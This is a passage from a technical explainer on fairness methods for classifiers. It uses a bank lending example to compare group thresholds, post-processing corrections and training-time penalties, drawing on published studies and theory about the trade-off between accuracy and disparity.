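Like ordinary group thresholds, reject-option classification and calibrated equalized odds use the applicant's group when making each decision. The bank may not know the group or may not be allowed to use it. Some training-time methods need the group only during training, which is an advantage even when they offer no better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

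One alternative is to estimate the group from other information and tune a threshold for each estimated group, as Delaney and colleagues' toolkit allows. Mistakes in the estimate weaken the correction. Suppose the bank guesses correctly for 90% of each group, regardless of their scores, and lowers the threshold for people it believes are in group 2, which raises their acceptance rate by 10 points. Group 2's acceptance rate then rises by about 9 points and group 1's by about 1, because some of its members are misclassified, so the gap closes by about 8 points instead of 10. The bank can compensate with a larger change if it knows the error rate of its guesses, but it treats more people according to a group they don't belong to. In experiments without the attribute, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* found that first calibrating the predictions of group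 and label generally led to fairer classifiers.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, avoid thresholds. If a model takes the attribute as an input, they run it once for each possible value and average the two scores:

new score = ½ · (score if A = 0 + score if A = 1)

The bank doesn't need to know which value of the attribute is true. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original, but the acceptance gap shrank by at most 38%. Averaging removes only the direct effect of the attribute, so correlated features probably explain much of the remaining gap.

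### Why thresholds need held-out data

In high-capacity models, thresholds have an advantage over example weights because they are applied after training, so fitting every training example does not cancel their effect. But the bank has to choose them on data that was not used to train the network.

A network that has memorized its training data gives nearly every past repayer a score near 1 and nearly every defaulter a score near 0. On that data, each group's ROC curve runs through the top left corner, with no false positives and no missed repayers, so almost any pair of thresholds seems to satisfy equalized odds. The errors and the differences between groups appear only among new applicants, where the scores of repayers and defaulters overlap.

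Delaney and colleagues demonstrate the problem on tabular data with a decision tree trained on Adult using a training-time fairness method. The tree made no errors on the training data, so there was no gap to correct, but on test data the groups' true positive rates differed by 8.8 points. Choosing thresholds on held-out data reduced this gap to 1.1 points, with test accuracy at 81% in both cases. For boosted trees that predict complications after a heart attack, the gap with thresholds was 2.9 points instead of 11.8, and accuracy was 87% instead of 89%.

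Holding out data to set the thresholds can also reduce accuracy, because the model can no longer train on those records. A bank with millions of records would lose little, but one with 1,000 that sets aside a quarter may end up with a worse model. That loss should be counted as part of the thresholds' effect on accuracy.

### Small groups and noisy thresholds

The bank can only estimate each group's error rates from the people it has held out. If n of them repaid, the standard error of the true positive rate is

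√(TPR · (1 − TPR) / n)

If a group has 100 repayers in the held-out data and a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error of that rate is √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 5.7 points, so thresholds that exactly equalize the groups' true positive rates on the held-out data could easily leave a gap of 5 points among future applicants.

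The standard error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reducing it from 4 points to 1 takes 1,600 repayers, which means holding out 8,000 people in a group where 20% repay. Group 2 had only 100 repayers in the bank's records. If the bank held out a quarter of them, it would be setting that group's threshold from 25 people, with a standard error of 8 points. Aiming for exact equality makes little sense with so few repayers, because the bank is certain to lose accuracy and cannot tell whether it has achieved equality.

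### Threshold adjustment in eight evaluations

Narla's study, published in September 2026, shows how much these problems matter in ordinary use. He applied Fairlearn's threshold method to logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees in eight evaluations using seven data sources. None of the models was a neural network, but random forests, like neural networks, can fit their training data almost perfectly. Narla chose the thresholds on the training data, as in the examples in Fairlearn's documentation.

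The table gives the largest difference in positive prediction rates between any two groups, in percentage points, before and after the method enforced demographic parity.

| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Census income, race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Law school, race | 32.9 → 1.1 | not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 |
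| Law school, race (second version) | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| Student mathematics, sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
| Medical survey, race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Consumer loans, income band | 1.8 → 1.9 | not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.5 → 1.6 | not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 |

The method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points. Narla concludes that thresholds help most where the disparity is large, and advises measuring it first.

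Most of the failures in the first group came from very few people. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the census test set had two groups totaling 30 people. Since the measure compares the most and least favored groups, these few records could determine the result. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed for all six models on these two datasets. With gradient boosting, it fell from 36.1 to 20.0 points on COMPAS and from 30.2 to 7.8 points on the census data.

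The random forests failed on the student and medical data for a different reason. They were 100% and 99.6% accurate on their training data, so their scores there were a poor guide to their scores on new people. When Narla instead chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell from 23.5 to 0.7 points on the student data and from 8.6 to 3.7 on the medical data. The other two kinds of model overfit less, and the held-out thresholds reduced their gaps by less than the original thresholds had.

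Enforcing equalized odds gave similarly mixed results. On the first version of the law school data, gradient boosting's largest difference in error rates fell from 52.8 points to 0.7. All three models improved on the student data. On COMPAS, the census data and the medical survey, logistic regression and gradient boosting improved but random forests got worse.

Narla calculated the loss of accuracy for five of the evaluations, and it varied widely. On the second version of the law school data, the gap shrank by at least 95% with all three models, but accuracy fell by 1.0 points with the random forest, 14.8 with logistic regression and 15.9 with gradient boosting. Accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.3 points on the medical survey and by at most 3.5 on COMPAS and the census data.

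These figures overstate the accuracy lost to parity itself, as Narla partly acknowledges. The original models used their default threshold, while the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), so the adjustment changed the goal as well as adding a constraint. On the consumer loans, gradient boosting originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. Afterward it predicted default for about 40% in every income band, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The groups were equal mainly because the model now flagged far more people in all of them.

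The same change may explain why the gap grew on the farm loans. Gradient boosting originally predicted default for about 2% of borrowers, which left little room for groups to differ. After the adjustment, it predicted default for between 16% and 19%, and the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points even though the groups had become more similar in relative terms. The evidence that thresholds increase disparity when it is already low is therefore weak, because it comes from four cases in two datasets and the method changed the overall rate of predictions in at least two of them.

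### An audit that measured accuracy in two ways

Tomar (2025) encountered the same difficulty and measured its size in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, an audit study first posted in June 2025. He compared five methods on four tasks built from US census surveys: ordinary training, reweighing, two ways of blending training examples, and thresholds for equalized odds. He repeated the comparison over 28 ways of splitting the data for each task and five random seeds, mostly with logistic regression. He chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the data, again to maximize balanced accuracy.

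Tomar studied intersectional groups (combinations of race and sex) and excluded any with fewer than 25 people in the test data. The table shows the average loss from using thresholds, relative to ordinary training.

| | Accuracy lost | Balanced accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 13.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Worst intersectional group | 13.3 points | 3.2 points |

The two columns differ because a model can achieve high plain accuracy by predicting the more common outcome. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants would repay. A bank that lends to everyone is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it correctly identifies all of the repayers and none of the defaulters. If the bank raises the threshold until it correctly identifies 75% of repayers and 75% of defaulters, accuracy falls by 15 points and balanced accuracy rises by 25, even though the underlying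 score separates repayers from defaulters exactly as well as before.

Much of the 13.3-point loss for the worst group was a shift of this kind, as Tomar points out. The 3.2-point loss is closer to a real decline in the quality of decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of equalized odds either, because the base model had not been tuned for balanced accuracy. Tuning its threshold would have raised its balanced accuracy for the population as a whole, so the constraint probably lowered balanced accuracy by more than 5.7 points. Thresholds chosen to maximize plain accuracy under the same constraint would probably have lowered plain accuracy by less than 13.3 points. The averages also include runs in which Tomar hid some people's group labels, which the thresholds depend on.

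Thresholds lowered accuracy but reduced the intersectional gap in error rates by 8.7 points, compared with 0.4 for reweighing, which barely changed accuracy. The trade-off varied by task. For income prediction, accuracy fell by 9.5 points and the gap by 13.6. For predicting whether people had moved house, accuracy fell by 22.8 points and the gap by only 4.6. Tomar did not test any training-time methods, so his results don't show whether one would have reached the same gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

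The worst-off group lost less balanced accuracy than the population as a whole, so Tomar describes the result as leveling down. This fits the geometry of the hulls, since exact equalized odds limits every group to rates that the hardest group to predict can also reach.

Tomar also checked how often an improvement in fairness between races or between the sexes hid a deterioration among the intersectional groups. This happened in 94.2% of cases with thresholds, but also in 55.0% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Only 1.7% of the improvements from thresholds reduced accuracy by a point or less. Of those, 61.7% hid a deterioration, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% found when only the seed changed.

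## When adjusting decisions after training is optimal, and when it is not

The accuracy lost in Narla's and Tomar's experiments came partly from a change of goal, but the rest could come from the fairness constraint, the thresholds or the scores. Theory helps separate these causes. Adjusted thresholds are at least as accurate as any other method, at any stage, with the same disparity if the scores are Bayes-optimal and the bank may use each applicant's group. However, adjusting thresholds cannot make up for scores that lack information a fair decision needs.

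### Why no method beats thresholds on perfect scores

Suppose the bank knows the true probability p that each applicant will repay. Accepting the applicant is right with probability p, and refusing is right with probability 1 − p. Accepting instead of refusing therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Compared with rejecting them, accepting someone with a score of 0.9 gains an expected 0.8 correct decisions, while accepting someone with a score of 0.3 loses 0.4. If the bank will accept 40 people from a group, it does best with a threshold that accepts the 40 with the highest scores.

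Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use this argument to prove that group thresholds give the highest possible accuracy under demographic parity, and also when acceptance rates may differ by up to a fixed amount. The proof covers any classifier, including a neural network trained with a fairness penalty, because thresholds on perfect scores that match its acceptance rate in each group are at least as accurate.

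Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive where the thresholds should be. If both kinds of error cost the same and group 1 makes up a share π of applicants, their result gives

group 1: 0.5 + λ(1 − π)

group 2: 0.5 − λπ

where a larger λ puts more weight on narrowing the gap. With equal groups and λ = 0.4, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3. If group 2 makes up only a tenth of applicants, they are 0.54 and 0.14, so the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far. Reject-option classification, which moves both thresholds equally far in opposite directions, is therefore optimal for demographic parity when the groups are the same size. The thresholds that reweighing implies for the bank, 0.69 and 0.27, come close to this pattern without quite matching it.

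The bank starts with decisions near 0.5, where 2p − 1 is almost zero and a change loses little accuracy. To narrow the gap further, it has to change decisions that are more certain. Menon and Williamson prove that, on the best possible trade-off curve, each further reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the previous reduction of the same size. For example, going from a 5-point gap to none loses at least as much accuracy as going from 10 points to 5.

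Methods applied before or during training may reach the same optimum as adjusting decisions afterwards. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) presents a resampling method, a training-time method that weights errors differently by group, and a threshold method, all designed to recover the same optimal classifier. Their accuracy would therefore differ only because of limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on what each method can use.

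### Equalized odds and imperfect scores

Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds. They start with any fair classifier that uses the whole application form and replace each applicant's decision with the one the classifier gives to a randomly chosen applicant from the same group with the same score. Everyone with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of repaying, whatever else the form contains, so the swap leaves each group's error rates unchanged. The new rule depends only on score and group, but it is as accurate and as fair as the original classifier. The best rule based on score and group, which the ROC-hull method finds, is therefore as accurate as the best fair classifier of any kind.

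Real scores are never perfect, so Hardt and colleagues also bound how much error an imperfect score adds. Let d be the largest difference in true or false positive rate between the real score and the optimal score, in either group and at any threshold. The best equalized-odds rule based on the real score then has an error rate at most 2√2 · d above the optimum. If d is 1 percentage point, the extra error is at most about 2.8 points.

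For demographic parity with known groups, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* shows that the extra error is at most twice the average distance between the score and the true probability. For example, scores that are off by 2 percentage points on average lower accuracy by at most 4 points.

The bank cannot calculate either bound without the true probabilities, and both can be far too pessimistic. Group thresholds depend only on how the score ranks people within each group. If a network gives 0.99 to everyone whose true probability is 0.7 and 0.999 to everyone at 0.8, its scores are badly wrong, but a threshold of 0.995 still separates the two sets. Thresholds lose accuracy when the score ranks people in the same group incorrectly or gives the same value to people whose true probabilities differ.

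### When the model keeps only a yes or no

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which correcting even the most accurate classifier gives a very poor result. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would repay (Y = 1) and half would not (Y = 0). The sensitive attribute A is 1 or 0 and matches Y for 90% of people. A single feature X, also 1 or 0, matches Y for 80%. A and X are independent among people with the same Y.

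| | Applicants | Would repay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, X = 1 | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| A = 1, X = 0 | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| A = 0, X = 1 | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| A = 0, X = 0 | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores X and accepts exactly the people with A = 1, for an error rate of 10%. A correction that uses only the group and this decision cannot distinguish between members of the same group, so it can only accept people at random within each group. Equalized odds then requires the same acceptance rate in both groups, which makes any such correction wrong half the time.

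A much better fair rule is to accept everyone with X = 1. This gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, for an error rate of 20%.

Using the scores in the last column solves the problem, because a threshold of 0.8 for people with A = 1 and 0.2 for people with A = 0 accepts exactly those with X = 1. These scores are Bayes-optimal, and no equalized-odds rule based on them has an error rate below 20%. Requiring equalized odds therefore raises the error rate by 10 percentage points in this example, and discarding the scores raises it by another 30.

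Woodworth and colleagues show that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, causes the same failure because the ideal output under that loss is also only a yes or no. Under the logistic loss, the usual choice for neural networks, the ideal output corresponds to the probability. A deep network can therefore keep the information needed to set thresholds, but if an experiment passes only the network's decisions to the post-processing method, the method will look worse than it is.

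### When the model ignores a useful feature

In their second example, Woodworth and colleagues keep the same data and the scores but restrict the model to a linear formula that may use only one feature. The model with the lowest squared error uses A. It gives a score of 0.9 to everyone with A = 1 and 0.1 to everyone else, for a squared error of 0.09. A model based on X, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, has a squared error of 0.16.

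Training without a fairness constraint therefore selects A, and everyone in a group gets the same score. No threshold can recover X, because the score does not use it. The best fair correction gives everyone 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A training-time method with the same one-feature limit could use X instead and get the 20% error rate. The same problem arises when the model may use both features but the total size of its coefficients is strictly limited. The best model then puts all its weight on A, so heavy regularization can have the same effect as a one-feature limit.

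Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training, but their method also uses post-processing. It trains a classifier on half of the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then uses the other half to correct the remaining disparity. They prove that removing a remaining gap of α in the error rates raises the overall error by at most α, so the correction adds little error when the gap is small.

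The one-feature model is calibrated within each group, since 90% of people with A = 1 do repay. Calibration by group therefore does not guarantee that a score is good enough. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that a stronger condition, multicalibration, is sufficient. Multicalibration requires the score to be right on average within each group and within the subsets that a chosen class of models can pick out. Thresholds on such a score are as accurate as the best fair model in that class, even if the score is far from Bayes-optimal.

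The one-feature model fails this test if the class includes the rule "predict X". Among people with A = 1, X = 0 and a score of 0.9, only 69% repay. Correcting this error gives people with different values of X different scores, so thresholds can separate them. A bank can look for violations of this condition on held-out data, but it cannot check Bayes-optimality this way.

### How good a deep network's scores are

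Deep networks should be better suited to post-processing than simple models because a high-capacity model is not limited to one feature. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* argues that near-optimal scores are achievable because engineers can now train such large models. But a network that could represent the best scores may not learn them.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has. In the example above, a model with all four correct scores makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 as a model that uses only A, so both have a 10% error rate. After correction for equalized odds, the first has a 20% error rate and the second 50%. Engineers who choose a base model by accuracy alone could pick either, but choosing by logistic loss would lead them to the first.

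Deep networks often rely on simple features when more complex ones are available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that when several features each predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest. Replacing all the others with random values left the outputs unchanged, although the same architectures could learn the complex features when they had to. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for small networks and find that models trained on Waterbirds also depend on only a few dimensions of the input. If the simple feature is a proxy for the sensitive attribute, a network's scores may reflect little of the differences within each group.

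In the 2020 tests, however, the ignored features could not have improved the predictions. In Woodworth and colleagues' data, X improves the scores, so a model benefits from using it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of when this benefit is large enough for a model to learn the feature. It treats learning as compression. A more complex feature takes more bits to describe, and a learner adopts it only when it saves more than those extra bits in describing the labels. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

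In the example, using X in addition to A can save about 0.1 bits per applicant. If a network needed 1,000 bits to describe how to read X from a photograph, the theory predicts that it would not use X until it had roughly 9,500 training examples. Large datasets should therefore make post-processing safer, although Marty and colleagues also find conditions in which more data leads networks to learn complex but unreliable cues.

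Overconfidence is harmful when it comes from memorization. Suppose each form contains enough irrelevant detail to be unique, and the network gives every new applicant the outcome of one similar past applicant with the same A and X. Someone with a true probability of 0.69 then gets a score near 1 in 69% of cases and near 0 in the rest. The model is still 85% accurate, only 5 points below the best possible, but its scores are random yes-or-no decisions. After the best correction for equalized odds, the error rate is 45% instead of 20%. This is an extreme case, since real networks usually generalize from many examples, but it shows how a small loss of accuracy in the base model can become a large one after correction.

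Rescaling all the scores with one increasing formula, a common remedy for overconfidence, leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot improve the results of group thresholds. A correction that depends on the input can change the ranking. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, tested such a correction on networks that distinguish real faces from computer-generated ones. They trained a small network on held-out images to adjust the detector's score, using that score and 512 numbers that a separate face recognition network computed from the image. The small network needed no group labels and was trained without a fairness penalty.

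On one detector, the correction reduced calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, by 73%. Two earlier fairness methods that alter a trained detector made its calibration worse. Brown and Russell tested two detectors on this dataset, and on both, their correction had the highest overall and worst-group accuracy over 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. It beat group thresholds chosen to maximize worst-group accuracy. The face recognition network supplied information that the original score may have lacked, so better calibration probably explains only part of the gain.

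### When the decision cannot depend on the group

If the bank cannot use each applicant's group, Menon and Williamson show that the best threshold depends on the probability that the applicant belongs to each group:

threshold for x = P(group 1 | x) · t₁ + P(group 2 | x) · t₂

With t₁ = 0.7 and t₂ = 0.3, an applicant whose form suggests a 75% chance of being in group 1 faces a threshold of 0.6. Applying the likelier group's threshold of 0.7 would use less information. Uncertainty weakens any correction based on an estimated group, so the bank has to choose t₁ and t₂ again for this setting.

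Lipton and colleagues prove that a decision rule that cannot use group membership is never more accurate than separate thresholds for each group that give the same acceptance rates. This applies to training-time methods that use the group only during training. They illustrate this with simulated hiring data in which past decisions depended only on work experience, and women averaged 5 years compared with 11 for men. A training-time method narrowed the hiring gap by using hair length, an irrelevant feature that differed between the sexes. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom it would have rejected. Group thresholds never cause such reversals, because they preserve the order of scores within each group.

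Withholding group membership from a model reduces accuracy less the more other features reveal it. If the rest of the input fully determines the group, a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce group-specific thresholds without being given the group. Deep networks may come close to this with photographs or medical images. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly.

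Recent theory finds no built-in advantage for either training-time or post-processing methods when the group is unavailable. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the best fair classifier for any number of classes and give an algorithm for each stage. They prove that both algorithms approach the same optimal trade-off curve as the data grows. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also gives a method for each stage when there are several sensitive attributes.

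Noisy group labels do favor training-time methods in one respect. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) consider people who protect their privacy by sometimes reporting the wrong group at random. If a classifier ignores the reported group and its decisions satisfy exact equalized odds for the reported groups, they also satisfy it for the true groups. Thresholds based on the reported group lack this guarantee and can look fair on the noisy labels while being unfair to the true groups. Mozannar and colleagues restore the guarantee by combining training under a fairness constraint with a correction for the noise.

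### Giving post-processing the same flexibility

Ordinary thresholds act later than training-time methods, and they also see less, since they receive only a score and a group. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, separated the two differences. They leave a trained model fixed and add a correction T that can depend on every feature in the form:

new score = original score + T(x)

A typical training-time method minimizes

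prediction loss + λ · fairness penalty

FRAPPÉ keeps the same fairness penalty but trains only T, to minimize

distance from the original model's outputs + λ · fairness penalty

For linear regression with squared error, the two problems are identical. The original model is the best linear fit, so its errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Any other linear model's squared error is therefore the original model's error plus the average squared distance between the two models' outputs. The original error is constant, so minimizing the new model's error is the same as minimizing its distance from the original. Adding the same penalty to both objectives keeps them equivalent, so each λ gives the same final model whichever way the bank trains it. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

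No such proof exists for neural networks, so the FRAPPÉ paper tested the idea on three-layer networks, using a linear formula as the correction. It converted several training-time penalties, covering demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, into FRAPPÉ versions and repeated each test with 10 random seeds. The two versions had similar trade-off curves on Adult, COMPAS and two newer education datasets. Because FRAPPÉ reuses the original model at every setting, producing a full curve on Adult took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4 for one penalty and 14.8 instead of 113.4 for another.

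A more flexible correction also did better than one based on group membership. With random forests as the base models, FRAPPÉ reduced violations of equalized odds by 32% to 53% compared with a leading post-processing method that transforms each group's scores separately, while raising prediction error by no more than 2%. On the Adult dataset, the correction varied with marital status and family relationship even among people of the same sex. Those features help predict income, but a group threshold cannot vary with them.

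The additive correction can also repair Woodworth and colleagues' one-feature model. If T may use both A and X, it can cancel the original score's dependence on A and replace it with dependence on X. Under a strict equalized-odds requirement and squared distance, the closest fair scores are 0.69 for people with X = 1 and 0.31 for people with X = 0. A threshold of 0.5 gives the 20% error rate that no adjustment of the original score could reach. Since this correction is also made after training, the earlier adjustments failed because they lacked X, not because they came after training.

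Adjusting decisions after training can work better than training-time mitigation when few people have group labels. Ţifrea and colleagues trained models on the Adult dataset with group labels for only a small part of the data. The training-time method overfitted its fairness penalty to those few people. Stopping training early limited the overfitting but made the model worse at predicting income, and the method barely beat a rule that gave the favorable outcome to randomly chosen people. FRAPPÉ, which applies its correction after training, reached a similarly small gap between groups with a much lower prediction error because its base model could first learn from all the data.

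These experiments used only tabular data, where a linear formula can use the columns directly as features. A linear formula would be far less useful on the pixels of a photograph. For images, the correction would need features from a trained network, as in Brown and Russell's deepfake detectors, and it could recover only the information those features still contain.

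## Training-time methods, and what happens when training error is near zero

On small networks and tabular data, FRAPPÉ matched training-time methods by applying the same fairness penalties after training. The case for training-time methods should be stronger for deep networks, because they learn their own features and could learn different ones under a fairness constraint. But many deep networks make no errors on their training data, so a method that compares the groups' training errors has nothing to correct.

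### Three training objectives

The most common training-time method adds a penalty for the gap between groups to the loss. Error rates jump whenever a decision flips, so gradient descent cannot minimize a gap in error rates directly. Engineers penalize a smooth substitute instead, such as the difference in average loss:

average loss + α · |average loss in group 1 − average loss in group 2|

A larger α puts more weight on equality. For equalized odds, the penalty uses the model's probability p instead of its decision. A borrower who repaid and has p = 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a wrongful refusal, and a defaulter with p = 0.2 counts as 0.2 of a bad loan. The penalty adds up these fractions in each group and compares the totals.

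A substitute can differ a lot from the measure it replaces. The equalized-odds formula that Cherepanova and colleagues used divides each group's wrongful refusals by the size of the whole group instead of by the number who repaid. In the lending example, group 1 had 6 wrongful refusals among 100 applicants and group 2 had 8 among 100. The formula gives a gap of 2 points, although the true positive rates differ by 30.

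Other penalties measure how strongly the model's outputs depend on the sensitive attribute. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments with training-time methods on tabular and image data. A penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of dependence, gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy among the methods they tested. They could usually control a method's trade-off by adjusting the weight on its penalty, except with adversarial debiasing.

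With a penalty, the bank has to find by trial and error which α produces an acceptable gap. Constrained optimization lets it state the largest gap it will accept. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn this problem into a series of ordinary training rounds. If group 1 has the higher acceptance rate and ε is the largest permitted gap, they minimize

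error + λ · (acceptance rate in group 1 − acceptance rate in group 2 − ε)

Each round trains a classifier for the current λ, then raises λ if the gap is above the allowed limit and lowers it if the gap is below. The final model picks one of the rounds' classifiers at random for each applicant.

Each round can use any learning algorithm that accepts weights. Suppose the groups are the same size and λ = 0.1. If we multiply the objective by the number of borrowers, accepting someone from group 1 adds 0.2 to the total, and accepting someone from group 2 subtracts 0.2.

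| | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group 2, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

If λ rises above 0.5, accepting a group 1 repayer incurs a larger penalty than refusing one, so the next round trains the classifier to refuse them. The method can therefore change labels as well as weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final mixture has the lowest training error of any mixture that meets the constraint, up to a small tolerance. The proof assumes that every round finds the best classifier for its weights, which neural network training does not guarantee.

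The third approach drops the comparison between groups and minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimize, over all models θ, the largest average loss of any group

This is the objective of group DRO. It permits a gap to remain, and it gives no credit for making the better-served group worse.

### What joint training could save

If a score omits a useful feature, as in Woodworth and colleagues' one-feature model, group thresholds cannot recover it, but training under the fairness constraint could select that feature from the start. A deep network is far more flexible, and training its features and decision boundary together under a fairness constraint might lead it to classify hair color from the hair itself instead of from cues to gender.

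Fairness constraints on the earlier layers save accuracy only if ordinary training would have missed the useful features. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CelebA, where an ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 26.8%. The researchers cut the hair out of photographs, placed it on a gray background, and retrained just the last layer on 428 of these images. On the remaining hair-only images, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for a network that had learned its features from balanced data. The ordinary network had evidently learned to recognize hair color, but its last layer had combined the features badly. The hair-only images contain no faces, so they are easier in one respect than real photographs. Still, the result suggests that fairness constraints on the earlier layers would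 have added little on this task.

### When a network makes no training errors

Suppose a network classifies all 1,000 of the bank's past borrowers correctly. It then satisfies equalized odds on the training data, as any perfect classifier does, and the training objective becomes

average loss + α · 0

and a larger α changes nothing. The smooth substitutes shrink too, because the probabilities approach 1 for everyone who repaid and 0 for everyone who defaulted. Constrained optimization has no violation to correct, and the worst group's loss is as close to zero as everyone else's. Example weights fade in such networks for a related reason.

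The penalty can still have some effect earlier in training, before the network has fitted every example. But it is also small at the very start, because an untrained network's predictions are random and its error rates are similar in every group.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, derive what determines the gap on new data. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For a new photograph x, the main prediction is the one that most of these networks make. The expected error on x has three parts:

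- The noise N(x) is how often the label differs from the best possible prediction.
- The bias B(x) is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible one, and 0 otherwise.
- The variance V(x) is how often a single network departs from the main prediction.

Together they give

expected error on x = c₁(x) · N(x) + B(x) + c₂(x) · V(x)

where c₁ and c₂ are multipliers that depend on the loss. Averaging over the people in each group, and including the multipliers in N and V, gives the expected gap between the groups' error rates:

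gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

In a small model, noise and bias cause most of the errors and variance is minor, so

gap ≈ |(N₁ + B₁) − (N₂ + B₂)|

Noise and bias also show up as errors on the training data, so if an engineer balances the groups' training errors, much of that balance should carry over to new people.

Large image classifiers differ in two ways. Image datasets usually record one label per photograph, so there is no disagreement to count as noise. Zietlow and colleagues also set the bias to about zero, because the network is flexible enough to represent the correct answer for every image. This leaves

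gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

Suppose 4 out of every 100 such networks misclassify a typical photograph from group 1, and 15 out of 100 misclassify a typical one from group 2. The majority is right in both cases, so there is no bias. Every network also classifies its own training data perfectly, so an engineer can measure the 11-point gap between the groups only on held-out data.

Setting the bias to zero is a rough approximation, because a network that could represent the right answer may not learn it, whichever sample it trains on. For example, the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence misclassified most blond men in CelebA. If networks trained on other samples failed on the same men, the main prediction for those photographs would be wrong, and the formula would count that as bias. The failure would still not appear in the training errors, so the argument against relying on them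 holds whether or not the bias is zero.

The noise assumption matters more for lending. People with nearly identical applications can have different outcomes, and a network that cannot tell them apart will make training errors. Zietlow and colleagues accept that training-set methods may work when a dataset contains conflicting labels for the same input.

### Why demographic parity does not vanish

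A demographic parity penalty does not have this problem. A network that fits all the bank's records accepts 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so a penalty on that 40-point gap remains active throughout training.

The choice of method still matters when networks fit every label they receive. Suppose the bank uses Agarwal and colleagues' rounds with such networks. As long as λ is below 0.5, changing the weights does not affect their training decisions. Above 0.5, the labels of all group 1 repayers and all group 2 defaulters flip at once, and the next network refuses everyone in group 1 and accepts everyone in group 2. Using that network for two-sevenths of applicants and the original for the rest gives exact parity on the training data with a 20% error rate, the theoretical minimum for parity.

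Accuracy would be much lower on new applicants. If the original network is 87% accurate on them, as in the lending example, the mixture is about 71% accurate, while the maximum under parity is about 80%. The mixture reverses decisions regardless of how certain they are, because the network gives everyone in its training data equally confident scores. Thresholds set on held-out scores would change the least certain decisions first.

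Parity on the training data may not carry over to new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with and without fairness penalties. With every method, the disparity was larger on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties slightly reduced this gap, but others increased it, sometimes to twice its size without a penalty.

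They also prove an upper limit on the average discrepancy for demographic parity. For a training set of n people, with n₁ and n₂ in the two groups, it is roughly

√(n · I / 2) · (1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2))

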